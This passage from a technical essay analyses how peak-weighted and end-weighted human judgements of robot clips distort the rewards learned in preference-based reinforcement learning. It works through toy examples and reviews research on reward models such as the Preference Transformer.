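A version with robot clips would not need many people. If recency raised the share of choices for the late reward from 50% to 60%, about 200 independent choices would usually be enough to detect it. Varying clip length would help separate fading memory from a preference for improvement.

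The two final states would have to match in every way that matters, including speed and damage. Viewers might also take a late improvement as a sign that the robot is learning, and so expect it to do better than the other robot afterwards, even though both end in the same state. To rule this out, the experimenters could tell viewers that the same fixed program controls both robots and show them that both runs continue identically after the clips end.

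## What a summing model learns from peak-weighted and end-weighted choices

A viewer's bias affects the trained agent only through the rewards that the program fits to the viewer's choices. If the viewer favours late or intense moments, there may be no step rewards whose sums reproduce those choices, so the program fits the rewards that come closest. A small worked example with invented viewers can show what those rewards look like, though its assumptions are much simpler than the conditions of a real training run.

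The viewer gives each clip a score, and the program gives each kind of step a value. The program predicts a clip's score by adding the values of its steps, and it picks the values that minimise the average squared error. We first assume that the steps in a clip are statistically independent. Real systems fit choices by minimising cross-entropy, so their numbers would differ, but least squares is a standard way to recover step rewards from a single score. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, use it for agents that receive only their total reward after each run. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) describes a sum of step rewards as a common approximation for the score of a whole episode.

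### End weights in clips cut at random

Let r(x) be the true reward of a step of kind x, f(x) the value that the program learns for it, and w_t the weight that the viewer gives to position t in a clip of H steps. If we measure r and f from their averages, constants drop out. Because the steps are independent, the expected squared error splits into one part per step:

$$E\Big[\Big(\sum_t w_t\, r(x_t) - \sum_t f(x_t)\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_t E\big[\big(w_t\, r(x_t) - f(x_t)\big)^2\big].$$

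If the program cuts clips at random moments, each kind of step turns up equally often at every position. For each kind, the program needs the single number that comes closest to all of the viewer's weighted values, from $w_1 r(x)$ to $w_H r(x)$. That number is their average, so

$$f(x) = \bar{w}\, r(x),$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight. For B-Pref's myopic teacher, with γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the average weight is about 0.2. Every learned reward is then a fifth of the true one. Shrinking all rewards by the same factor doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the agent learns the right thing.

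The recency effect still means that the program needs more labels. The best possible sum accounts for only 38% of the variance in the myopic teacher's scores. The other 62% depends on the order of the steps, which a summing model ignores, so it acts as noise. With enough labels this noise averages out, which may be one reason why the myopic teacher did so little consistent harm in benchmark tests.

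The result carries over to choices if the reward is a weighted sum of normally distributed features. Otherwise it holds only approximately.

### Clips that follow the task from start to finish

The weights average out only because every kind of step appears early in some clips and late in others. They don't average out if each clip shows a whole run. Whole runs suit viewers who look ahead, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend, but they are the worst case for viewers with a recency effect, because the early phase of the task always gets the low weights.

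Suppose each 50-step clip shows a delivery robot crossing a courtyard for 25 steps and then following the customer's garden path for 25. The program can tell the two places apart, so it learns each place's rewards separately. Each learned reward is the true reward multiplied by the average weight in that half of the clip. With γ = 0.9, the average weight is 0.027 for the courtyard and 0.371 for the path, so a step on the path counts about 14 times as much as a step in the courtyard.

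Now suppose the robot cuts through a flower bed in the courtyard. This does 10 points of damage but puts it in a slightly better position on the path, which is worth 1 point.

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Damage in the courtyard | −10 | −0.27 |
| Better position on the path | +1 | +0.37 |
| Both together | −9 | +0.10 |

An agent trained on the learned reward drives through the flower bed every time. It would avoid the bed only if the damage were more than 14 times the later gain.

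The imbalance is smaller at the decay rates measured in people. With Hamberg and de Ridder's 26-second time constant, a step in the second half of a one-minute run counts about 3 times as much as one in the first half. With Vestergaard and Schultz's average of 12.2 seconds, it counts about 12 times as much. In a two-second clip, with the 26-second constant, a step in the second half counts only 4% more than one in the first.

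More accurate predictions don't rule out this kind of error. If the state included a countdown timer, the program could learn a separate reward for each moment of the run and reproduce the end-weighted scores exactly, even though the learned reward would be badly wrong.

### A harm followed by a gain

Steps in real clips are not independent. In one common pattern, a harm leads to a later gain, and because the harm always comes first, some of the bias returns even when clips start at random.

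Say the robot occasionally takes a kerb too fast and jolts its parcel, and the ground it has gained pays off exactly ten steps later. Such events are rare, and the program cuts 50-step clips at random. Most clips that show either moment show both, with the gain later and therefore more heavily weighted. Solving the least-squares problem with γ = 0.9 gives the pair a learned value of

$$0.149 \times \text{harm} + 0.220 \times \text{gain}.$$

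The gain counts about one and a half times as much as the harm. A jolt that loses 10 points and then gains 7 has a true value of -3 but a learned value of +0.05, so the agent goes ahead. The bias is much milder than with whole runs because some clips stop between the harm and the gain. These clips show the harm near the end, where the viewer weights it heavily, without the gain that follows.

Behaviour that hardly changes within a clip, such as steady walking, has the opposite effect and keeps an end-weighted score close to the total.

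### One peak in the viewer's score, five in the sum

Peak weights distort the learned reward even when clips start at random and the steps are independent. Let the viewer score a ten-step clip by its best moment alone, and let the true reward of each step be a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The best additive fit values a step by how much it changes the expected score of its clip. If one step has reward x, the expected score is

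$$E[\max(x, \text{best of the other nine})] = x \cdot x^9 + \int_x^1 m \cdot 9m^8\, dm = \frac{9}{10} + \frac{x^{10}}{10}.$$

The learned value of a step is therefore $x^{10}/10$ plus a constant. The slope of this curve at x is $x^9$, the probability that the other nine steps are all worse, so a small improvement to a step raises its learned value in proportion to how often that step is the best in its clip.

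This almost never happens for ordinary steps. Without the constant, a true reward of 0.5 gives a learned value of 0.0001, 0.7 gives 0.003, 0.9 gives 0.035 and 1.0 gives 0.1. The learned value rises about 24 times as much from 0.9 to 1.0 as from 0.5 to 0.7, although the true reward rises only half as much.

Here is what this does to four clips, again leaving out the constant:

| Clip | True total | Viewer's score | Learned total |
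|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of 0.7 | 7.0 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Five steps of 1.0 and five of 0.3, alternating | 6.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One step of 1.0 and nine of 0.75 | 7.75 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Five steps of 0.98 and five of 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.98 | 0.41 |

The steady clip has a higher true total reward than the alternating one but a far lower learned total, so an agent that can choose between the two styles will alternate between sprinting and stalling.

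The viewer would also have preferred the alternating clip, but the program has not learned what the viewer likes. The learned reward ranks the fourth clip well above the third, even though the third has the higher true total and the viewer prefers it. This happens because the viewer counted one peak per clip, while the summing model adds a bonus for every step near the top.

More data wouldn't help, because the distorted values fit the viewer's scores better than the true rewards do. They account for 57% of the variance in the scores, compared with 25% for the true rewards when scaled as well as possible.

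An agent that can get a reward of 1.0 at every step will still do so, since $x^{10}$ rises with x. But it can choose badly when it has to trade some steps against others, or a safe step against a gamble. A 30% chance of 1.0, with nothing otherwise, has an average true reward of 0.3 and an average learned reward of 0.03. A guaranteed 0.7 has a learned reward of 0.003, so the agent takes the gamble even though its average true reward is lower.

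The flat part of the curve causes a separate problem during training. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) cites a proof by Razin and colleagues that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be so flat that an agent trained on it struggles to improve. A robot whose steps are mostly worth 0.3 to 0.6 would get almost no signal from $x^{10}/10$ about how to improve.

The reward function needs a memory to count only one peak. It could give the agent reward for each improvement on the best moment so far, and these rewards would add up to the viewer's score, apart from a constant. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) treats the peak-end rule this way, as a hidden state that changes during the episode. Its example is a holiday planner that learns from customers' star ratings. A model of those ratings needs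 memory even if the customers' enjoyment of each moment doesn't depend on earlier ones.

The distortion is smaller if the viewer follows the full peak-end rule, with half the weight on the best step and half on the last. The learned value is then $(x^{10} + x)/20$. The $x$ comes from the end term, which in randomly cut clips is a scaled copy of the true reward. The learned value therefore reflects ordinary differences in reward again, although the alternating clip still scores higher than the steady one, 0.58 to 0.36.

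The other change is to let neighbouring steps have similar rewards. If a ten-step clip consists of n equal stretches and the reward is constant within each stretch, the learned value of a step with true reward x is $x^n/10$. This is proportional to the true reward when there is one stretch, and to its square when there are two. Peak weighting should therefore do little harm to steady walking and much more to tasks with many separate events. Longer clips usually contain more separate stretches, so they should increase the harm even if the viewer's rule stays the same.

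### Bad moments, and how long they last

If a viewer scores clips by their worst moment, the learned value is the mirror image, $-(1-x)^{10}/10$, and only very bad steps matter. A clip with nine perfect steps and one step of 0 has a true total of 9.0, while ten dull steps of 0.35 total 3.5. The learned reward still favours the dull clip, giving it −0.01 and the better clip −0.10. An agent trained on this reward avoids very bad steps but gains almost nothing by improving on mediocre ones.

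Adding up can also make penalties too small, which is more dangerous. Suppose that a viewer adds up a robot's progress correctly but deducts 20 points if it hits a kerb at all, however often it does so. The true cost is 20 points per strike. If a proportion p of the steps in 50-step clips are kerb strikes, scattered independently, the learned penalty for one strike is

$$20\,(1-p)^{49}.$$

The power of 49 appears because a strike changes the viewer's score only if none of the other 49 steps is a strike too.

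| Share of steps that are kerb strikes | Learned penalty per strike |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.2 |
| 5% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 0.1 |

At 5%, the robot will hit a kerb whenever doing so saves it 2 points. If the program keeps refitting the reward to recent clips, the problem could get worse with each refit, because hitting more kerbs lowers the penalty for each one, which leads the robot to hit more. A robot that rarely hits kerbs gets nearly the right penalty.

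This is duration neglect in clips of equal length. It works in much the same way when bad steps come in a row. Suppose one-step and nine-step scrapes along the kerb are equally common, no clip contains more than one scrape, most contain none, and the viewer deducts 20 points for either kind. A summing model fits these judgements best by deducting about 2.4 points per scraping step. It then deducts 2.4 points for a short scrape, which should lose 20, and 22 for a long one, which should lose 180.

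If a viewer judges clips by the average quality of their steps and ignores length, the viewer's choices mislead a summing model only when the clips differ in length. Adding a step of average quality doesn't change the average, so the model has to give such a step a reward of about zero. If the true reward is −1 for every move, the learned reward then gives the robot no reason to hurry.

### How wrong can a model of people be?

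These examples are special cases of a general problem, which researchers have mostly studied for demonstrations. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program infers the reward a person is pursuing from the person's actions. This requires a model of how people act given their rewards, and that model is always somewhat wrong.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation and still lead the program to infer a reward that is about as wrong as it could be. The proof constructs a person who is biased toward exactly the actions that ended up in the data, with each bias confined to a range so small that it barely affects the person's overall behaviour. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The construction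 also wouldn't work for a choice between two clips, because with only two possible answers, a large bias toward one would noticeably change the person's behaviour.

For the reassuring result, write θ for the parameters of the true reward and θ̃ for the inferred ones. Then

$$E\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta \rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{(average divergence between the real and the assumed behaviour)}.$$

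The divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The bound assumes that a single reward fits the data best. It also assumes *strong log-concavity*, meaning the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward by at least c as the reward parameters change. In simple cases, this rules out an action that becomes less likely to be chosen and then more likely as one reward steadily rises.

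End-weighted viewers come close to meeting the second condition. Their scores are weighted sums, so the log-probability of each answer never curves upward, and a varied set of pairs can meet the rest of the condition. A bound of this kind should therefore hold for them, and it is most useful for short clips. If step rewards are independent and normally distributed, a viewer with the 26-second time constant would disagree with an adder on only about 0.7% of pairs of two-second clips.

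Peak-weighted viewers can break the condition. Suppose each delivered parcel is worth θ points and avoiding a child is worth 3. In clip A, the robot hands over two parcels at one moment and avoids a child at another. In clip B, it hands over one parcel. As θ rises from 0 to 1.5, clip A's peak stays at 3 while clip B's grows, so A's lead shrinks. Above 1.5, A's peak is 2θ and its lead grows again.

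Even where such a bound holds, it is a poor guide to how the agent will behave. The myopic teacher disagrees with a teacher who sums rewards on about 29% of pairs of 50-step clips, whether the program cuts the clips at random or shows whole runs. With random clips, the learned reward leads to the right behaviour, but with whole runs, the robot goes through the flower bed. The damage depends on whether the disagreements are related to the task.

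Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, make a related objection to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. The distance between two sets of rewards can be small when they lead to opposite behaviour, and large when they lead to the same behaviour. With randomly cut clips and end weights, for example, every reward is 80% too small, which counts as a large error, but the agent behaves perfectly.

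Skalse and Abate get much more pessimistic results when they measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies. They show that the standard models of behaviour can't guarantee an accurate reward if the person deviates from them even slightly. Suppose a viewer barely prefers one style of driving to another. This viewer's choices are close to coin flips, and so are those of a viewer with a weak preference the other way. A very small bias toward late or intense moments is therefore enough to make one viewer's choices look like the other's. This is a worst case, and it matters most for weak preferences.

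Another of their theorems shows that even a minute error in a model's discount factor can produce a reward nearly unrelated to the true one. It doesn't apply directly to end weights, because it covers models in which *potential shaping* has no effect on behaviour. Potential shaping gives the agent a bonus for entering certain states and takes it back when the agent leaves, so the best policy stays the same. A viewer who adds up the rewards in a clip does react to such a bonus if the clip ends before the agent leaves those states. The theorem is a bigger worry for models based on regret, which potential shaping leaves unchanged.

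An earlier paper, Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), offers a test that is easier to apply to clips. Its framework covers any data that could be computed from a reward function, including choices between clips. Skalse and Abate prove that an assumed model is safe against a particular kind of error only if the person's data are exactly what that model would produce from some other reward function equivalent to the true one. Two reward functions are equivalent if, for example, they rank all policies in the same order.

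End-weighted choices usually fail the first half of this condition, because they depend on the order of the steps and a sum does not. Peak-weighted choices also fail it, because a viewer who judges by the best moment sees a large difference between no good steps and one, but none between one and two. In a sum, those two differences have to be equal. The run with a countdown timer passes the first half, because some reward function explains every choice, but fails the second, because that function ranks policies differently from the true one.

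Failing this test means only that there is no guarantee. Skalse and Abate say that some algorithms may still work on data that is impossible under the model the algorithm assumes, and least squares with randomly cut clips is one that does.

### When a bias carries information

A bias can even help if the program accounts for it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, acting in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. One kind, *Extremal*, is a simple model of duration neglect, in which the person tries to reach the best single moment and doesn't care about the sum. A program given the correct model of each person then inferred the reward from the person's actions.

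Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, including Extremal, had at least one setting at which the program learned more from the irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. Rational people often act the same way even when their rewards differ, while some biased people's actions vary with their rewards and so reveal more about those rewards.

The program did much worse when it wrongly assumed that the people were rational apart from some random error. In some cases, it would have done better to ignore their behaviour and keep its initial guess. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to avoid most of this drop in performance.

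Something similar should hold for clips. If the program knows that a viewer judges by the peak, each choice compares two single steps, which a comparison of two sums never does. But the program learns very little about ordinary steps. In the ten-step example, a step of 0.5 is the best in its clip only once in 512 times, so the program would need a huge number of labels to estimate that step's value accurately, even with a perfect model of the viewer.

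Known end weights have no such blind spot unless they are close to zero. If two kinds of step appear equally often in every clip, we can't work out how much each is worth from sums alone, however many we have, but an end-weighted viewer's preference for one order over the other shows which kind is better.

Using this information requires knowing or learning the weights, and learning them from the same choices as the reward is risky. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a program that looks for the simplest joint explanation of a person's rewards and biases will always find some useless explanations that fit just as well.

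### Policies trained on biased labels

Few experiments have measured the true return of a policy trained on choices with either kind of bias. For end weights, the clearest evidence is still the benchmark tests with the myopic teacher, which used randomly cut clips.

Kim and Choi trained simulated running and hopping robots for 12 simulated users, each with their own favourite style of movement. The users compared 25-step clips, and in one condition their labels contained a mixture of B-Pref's five flaws, including end weighting. The scores below measure how satisfied the users really were with the trained robots, averaged over three runs. The score with clean labels comes first, followed by the score with flawed labels. Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, uses policies trained for some users as starting points for others.

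| Task | Standard reward learning | CurriPO |
|---|---|---|
| Running, speed only | 0.34 → 0.31 | 0.51 → 0.39 |
| Running, speed and energy use | 0.22 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.34 |
| Hopping, speed only | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.36 → 0.37 |
| Hopping, speed and height | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.33 → 0.34 |

Flawed labels clearly did harm in one of the eight comparisons and came with a clear improvement in another. Because the five flaws are mixed together, we can't tell from the results what end weighting did by itself.

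The Extremal people of Chan and colleagues are the closest match for peak weights, but they act instead of judging clips, and the experiment measured how well the program inferred their rewards, not true return. The same paper measures true return for short-sighted drivers in a simulated merging task, where a known bias again made the reward easier to infer. Planning on the inferred reward earned 94% of the best possible return when the driver had looked three steps ahead, 98% for five steps and 86% for seven.

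The damage a distorted reward does also depends on how hard the agent pursues it. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tests a planner that samples many action sequences and favours those with a high learned reward. As the planner moved further from its starting point, the true return rose and then fell on two walking tasks, but fell from the start on two of the robot-arm tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate. On the drawer task, rewards learned from human labels did somewhat worse than rewards learned from simulated labels on the same 300 pairs, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Peak or end weighting could produce such a gap, but so could ordinary labelling mistakes.

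A reward learned from peak-weighted labels would be especially easy for such a planner to exploit. The more the planner searches, the more peaks it can fit into one plan, and it gets a bonus for each peak, although the viewer would have counted only one.

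## Reward models that learn which moments count

A reward model that only adds up the reward from each moment can't represent a viewer giving one moment extra weight, so it treats that moment as having more reward. Some newer models instead learn from viewers' choices both how good each moment was and how much it affected the choice. Others keep a running memory of the clip, which can represent the best or worst moment so far.

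### Weights from the whole clip

The best-known model with learned weights is the Preference Transformer, published in 2023. Its developers doubted that each step has a value of its own and that all steps count equally, and they cite Kahneman's work on people's sensitivity to striking moments. In *Preference Transformer*, the probability of a choice is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{t \in A} w_t\, r_t - \sum_{t \in B} w_t\, r_t\Big).$$

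The reward $r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step t. The weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip, including what comes after step t, so it can pick out a peak.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, computes each step's reward and weight. At each step it produces a list of 256 numbers that summarises the clip so far. A final layer turns each summary into a reward and two more lists, called a key and a query. The layer compares every query with every key and converts the matches into shares that add up to 1 for each query. A step's weight is the average share its key gets across all queries.

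The weights in a clip therefore also add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average. This builds duration neglect into the model, although its developers only compared clips of equal length. The peak-end rule is the special case in which only two steps have any weight.

In the earlier delivery robot example, the clip with a kerb strike (1, 1, −2, 1 and 0.5) scores 0.3 with equal weights and the steady clip (0.5 at every step) scores 0.5, so the model predicts that 55% of viewers will choose the steady clip. If the kerb strike gets half of the weight and the other four steps share the rest equally, the first clip's score falls to −0.56 and the prediction rises to 74%.

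### Better robots, for unclear reasons

The developers tested the model on fixed recordings of simulated robots. They labelled the clips themselves, comparing 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips for each dataset. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way to a goal. The other tasks were hopping, walking and moving objects with a robot arm. The table shows averages over eight runs. Results for the arm are success rates, and the rest are scores on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert's.

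| Tasks | Standard model | Memory, equal weights | Preference Transformer | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The model with memory and equal weights was a different kind of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the weights contributed.

The developers also replaced their own labels with labels from a program that adds up the task reward and has no peak or recency effect. On AntMaze, the Preference Transformer still scored 50.0, while the standard model scored 26.3. Most of its advantage on that task must therefore come from something other than modelling human judgement better. The developers suggest that access to history lets the network learn rewards that guide the agent better.

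The hopping and walking results look like better evidence for the psychological explanation, because the two models scored about the same with the program's labels (80.1 and 79.6) and the large gap appeared only with human labels. But most of that gap comes from one hopping dataset, on which the standard model averaged 11.6 and its scores varied enormously from run to run.

Later comparisons on robot-arm tasks are less favourable to the Preference Transformer. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on eight such tasks. With 200 simulated labels per task, the Preference Transformer succeeded 39% of the time on average and the standard model 42%. On the ten tasks of Taranovic and colleagues, the Preference Transformer reached 73.5% with 500 comparisons, against 70.7% for a similar method without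 weights.

Memory can help a reward model for reasons unrelated to bias. The developers used 300 human comparisons and a reward model with memory to teach a one-legged robot to do double backflips. A reward based only on the current state and action failed to teach this because it doesn't record how many rotations the robot has made.

### What a spike in the weights means

In two example clips from the large maze, the learned weights spiked when the robot turned right towards the goal and when it flipped over, both events that a person would notice.

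This looks like a peak effect, but it could have come from the labelling instructions, which were to mark down a robot that had fallen or was heading the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal than the other robot. A labeller who looks ahead would also care about a flip, because a robot on its back is unlikely to get any further. The same events explain some of the disagreement between the human labels and the program's. In one pair, the program ranked the robot nearer the goal higher, but the human preferred the other one because the nearer robot had flipped.

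Gao and colleagues find the weights hard to interpret because the network never gets a label for a single step. On one task, they plotted the Preference Transformer's rewards next to the true rewards. Its rewards varied more than the standard model's, which were nearly flat, but were still far from the true rewards.

### The weights disappear before training

The Preference Transformer uses its weights to predict choices but not to train the policy. During policy training, the network takes the most recent 100 steps as input, and the agent receives only the reward for the current step. A weight would be difficult to use here because it depends on steps the agent has not yet taken.

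Suppose the viewer follows the peak-end rule, and the network learns the viewer's moment utilities as rewards and the whole peak-end pattern as weights. Training the agent on the rewards without the weights then removes the bias. The agent maximises total utility, even though the viewer's choices did not reflect it.

The training doesn't ensure this division. The network could keep its weights equal and use its memory to give a large reward whenever a step beats the best one so far. It would predict the same choices, but the agent would learn to seek peaks. And since the network processes only 100 steps at a time, the agent could earn the reward again once the old peak was no longer among them.

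Low weights also make a step's reward hard to learn from the labels, because the reward affects the predicted choice in proportion to the weight. If a dull step has a weight of 0.001 and its learned reward is too high by 5, the clip's score rises by only 0.005, and the predicted choice probability changes by about a tenth of a percentage point. An agent trained on the rewards without the weights receives the full error of 5. The error will be smaller if similar steps have high weights in other clips, because the same network predicts the rewards for all of them.

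### A memory of the run so far

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, by Early, Bewley and colleagues, uses a memory and no weights. A recurrent network, which updates its memory at every step, scores a run as

$$\text{score} = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

Here h is the memory and δ is the rule that updates it. The network learns the reward function, δ and the starting value of h from the scores of whole runs. The memory can represent something in the environment that is missing from the recorded state, or something in the viewer, such as a mood or a bias. Early and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same in either case.

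Four of their five tasks involve moving to a treasure zone. In one, the treasure subtracts points for the first 50 steps and adds them afterwards. In another it moves from side to side, in a third it gives no points until the agent has fetched a key, and in the fourth its value depends on how long the agent has spent in a charging zone. The fifth task is a modified version of the game Lunar Lander, in which the craft has to rest on its pad for 50 steps, take off and hover. The network's input doesn't include the clock, the key or the charge, so it has to learn from the scores that they matter.

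On the key task, the average squared error in predicting a run's score was 7.8 for a model without memory and 0.4 for the best overall version with memory. That version was also robust to bad labels. On nearly every measure, at least 30% of the scores had to be swapped before it performed as badly as the memoryless model did with perfect scores.

The agents received the memory along with the usual state. They needed it, since agents given the true reward but not the hidden information did poorly. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with the best version of the model learned to hover, while those trained with two other recurrent versions almost never did. The best version's agents even outperformed agents given both the true reward and the true hidden information, probably because the learned reward happened to guide them better.

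A program, not a person, supplied the scores in these experiments, and its hidden information always concerned the environment. The peak-end rule appears only as a proposed use, so it is still unknown whether the network could recover a viewer's bias from real judgements. People's judgements would also be harder to learn from, because a choice between two clips contains less information than an exact score. Early and colleagues leave learning from choices to future work.

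### A high weight or a high cost

If a labeller rejects every clip that contains a kerb strike, either kerb strikes are very bad or they attract a lot of attention. Both explanations can fit the same choices.

Two reward models score ten-step clips, and both give an ordinary step a value of 1. The first gives a kerb strike a value of −2 and nine times the weight of an ordinary step. The second gives it a value of −14 and weights every step equally. In both models, the weights add up to 1.

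| Kerb strikes in the clip | Score if a strike is worth −2 with nine times the weight | Score if a strike is worth −14 with equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −2.0 |

With at most one strike per clip, the two models predict exactly the same choices, however many labels the program collects. The trained robots would still behave differently once the program dropped the weights. Replacing an ordinary step with a kerb strike lowers the reward by 3 points in the first model and by 15 in the second. If hitting the kerb opens a shortcut worth 10 points, only the first robot will take it.

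Clips with two strikes distinguish these two models unless the reward can depend on earlier events in the clip. If it can, a model with equal weights could fit all three rows by valuing the first strike at −14 and the second at about −4.8.

This works for any way of scoring clips. Let S be the viewer's score for the steps seen so far, starting from zero, and let H be the length of the clip. With equal weights of 1/H, set

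$$r_t = H\,\big[S(\text{first } t \text{ steps}) - S(\text{first } t-1 \text{ steps})\big].$$

If the reward at each moment can depend on what came before, it can equal the change in the viewer's score for the clip so far. These changes add up to the viewer's score for the whole clip, so the model can reproduce every choice with equal weights. The Preference Transformer combines weights with history-dependent rewards, so fitting it to choices between whole clips can't establish whether the viewer weighted some moments more than others. Which explanation the model learns depends on the network's architecture and the details of training.

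Separating the rewards from the weights requires evidence about the moments themselves. One group of viewers could rate each moment with a slider, while a second group gave only an overall verdict on the same clips. The program could use the slider ratings as the rewards and fit the weights to the verdicts, much as Hamberg and de Ridder did for picture quality. Using separate groups would matter because rating a clip continuously can change the verdict on it. Clips that contain a single event would also help, since little else in them could receive weight, though people judge very short clips less reliably.

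Gao and colleagues get around the problem by not learning the weights from choices at all. Their method, SPW, takes one recording of an expert doing the task and measures the distance $d_t$ from each step of a labelled clip to the most similar step in the recording. The weight is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k/\tau}},$$

where τ controls how unequal the weights are. On the eight robot-arm tasks with 200 simulated labels, SPW succeeded 69% of the time on average, against 42% for the standard model it builds on. With 200 human labels on each of two tasks, it succeeded 56% and 70% of the time, compared with 19% and 39% for the Preference Transformer.

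Gao and colleagues also cite Kahneman and suggest that SPW does well with human labels because people judge by a few key states. But SPW weights states by their similarity to an expert's, and the states people notice can be the least similar ones. An expert driver's recording contains no kerb strikes, so a strike would probably get one of the lowest weights in its clip. The program would then have to learn an exaggerated penalty for strikes to explain why viewers reject that clip.

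### People who stop the robot

Interruptions also give evidence about which moments count, because they show when a person lost patience with the robot. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Participants could stop the arm at any time and show it a better path.

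Wang and Fitzgerald compared two assumptions about how the robot's value to the person changed before an interruption. The first was that the value fell at every step. The second, based on the peak-end rule, was that the value rose to a peak and then fell until the person stepped in. Nobody recorded when the peak occurred, so the program alternated between guessing its position and refitting the value function.

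The learned values were tested on two tasks: inferring where the person wanted the object to go and forecasting how soon the person would interrupt. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

| Assumed value before the interruption | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Average error in forecasting the interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Rises to a peak, then falls | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

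The steadily falling value did better at both forecasting and inferring the goal. The difference is clear for forecasting, but the 95% confidence intervals for inferring the goal overlap slightly. Wang and Fitzgerald used the falling value when they combined information from before and after the interruption.

This is evidence that people's opinions don't generally rise and then fall before they intervene. It provides little evidence about the peak-end rule, which concerns judgments made after an episode ends. A supervisor whose opinion of the robot fell steadily could still remember the run by its best and last moments. The peak-and-drop version was also at some disadvantage because the program could not place the peak in the first fifth of the period before the interruption, so this version included some improvement even in runs that went wrong from the start.

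Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a robot on the learned values. A useful next experiment on clip judgements would have people supervise a run, interrupting when something bothered them, and later judge a recording of it. Comparing the interruptions with the later judgements would show which of those moments still affected how people judged the run.

### Paying an agent for its peak and its end

If a viewer follows the peak-end rule, a program that models this and has learned the viewer's moment utilities can train an agent to maximise the peak-end score. A small change turns this score into a sum of step rewards, which ordinary algorithms can maximise.

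Let $u_t$ be the moment utility at step t and $m_t$ the best moment so far, starting from zero, the lowest possible utility in this example. The program adds $m_t$ to the state that the agent observes. At each step it pays the agent

$$a\,(m_t - m_{t-1}),$$

and at the last step it pays an extra $b\,u_T$. The improvements add up to the highest moment, so the total is the peak-end score. Here is a four-step run with a and b both set to one half:

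| Step | Moment utility | Best so far | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

The payments total 0.75, which is half of 0.9 plus half of 0.6.

The agent needs to track its best moment so far because the right action can depend on it. Suppose two steps remain. The robot can sprint, for utilities of 1.0 and then 0.5, or drive steadily, for 0.7 and 0.7. If its best moment so far is 0.5, sprinting gives a final score of 0.75 and steady driving gives 0.70. If its best moment so far is 1.0, sprinting still gives 0.75, but steady driving gives 0.85. A policy based only on the robot's position can't make the better choice in both cases.

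The construction also requires the agent to know when the run will end, and it fails if the program discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an improvement at step 100 would count 37% as much as the same improvement at step 1, so the agent would aim for an early peak.

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a general method for objectives other than a sum of rewards. It adds enough information about past rewards to the state to turn the problem into a standard one whose best policy is also best for the original. The paper also gives a condition under which this extra information can stay the same size however long the run is. Tracking a peak takes one extra number, while tracking an average takes two (the average so far and the number of steps).

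The same idea applies beyond peaks. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers preferences that can be expressed through a memory updated at each step. It proves that planning backwards from the end over that memory gives a policy as good as any that uses the full history. If nobody knows in advance what the agent should remember, the agent can try to learn this from experience. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes algorithms for doing so. In its example, a robot earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody has asked for it and has not yet been served.

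The policy's memory has to contain the right information. Preference Transformer reports a further test in which the policy also received the previous step's predicted reward as input. The AntMaze average fell from 49.4 to 37.8. The paper attributes the drop to the training algorithm, which had been tuned for policies without memory. The previous reward is also a poor record of a whole run, because it doesn't show how good the best moment so far was.

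For a viewer who judges by the worst moment, the program would track the lowest utility so far and penalize the agent each time utility fell below it. After one kerb strike, a second of the same severity would add no penalty unless it came at the very end. The method produces the run the viewer would rate most highly, but it doesn't settle whether people should want a robot that behaves this way.

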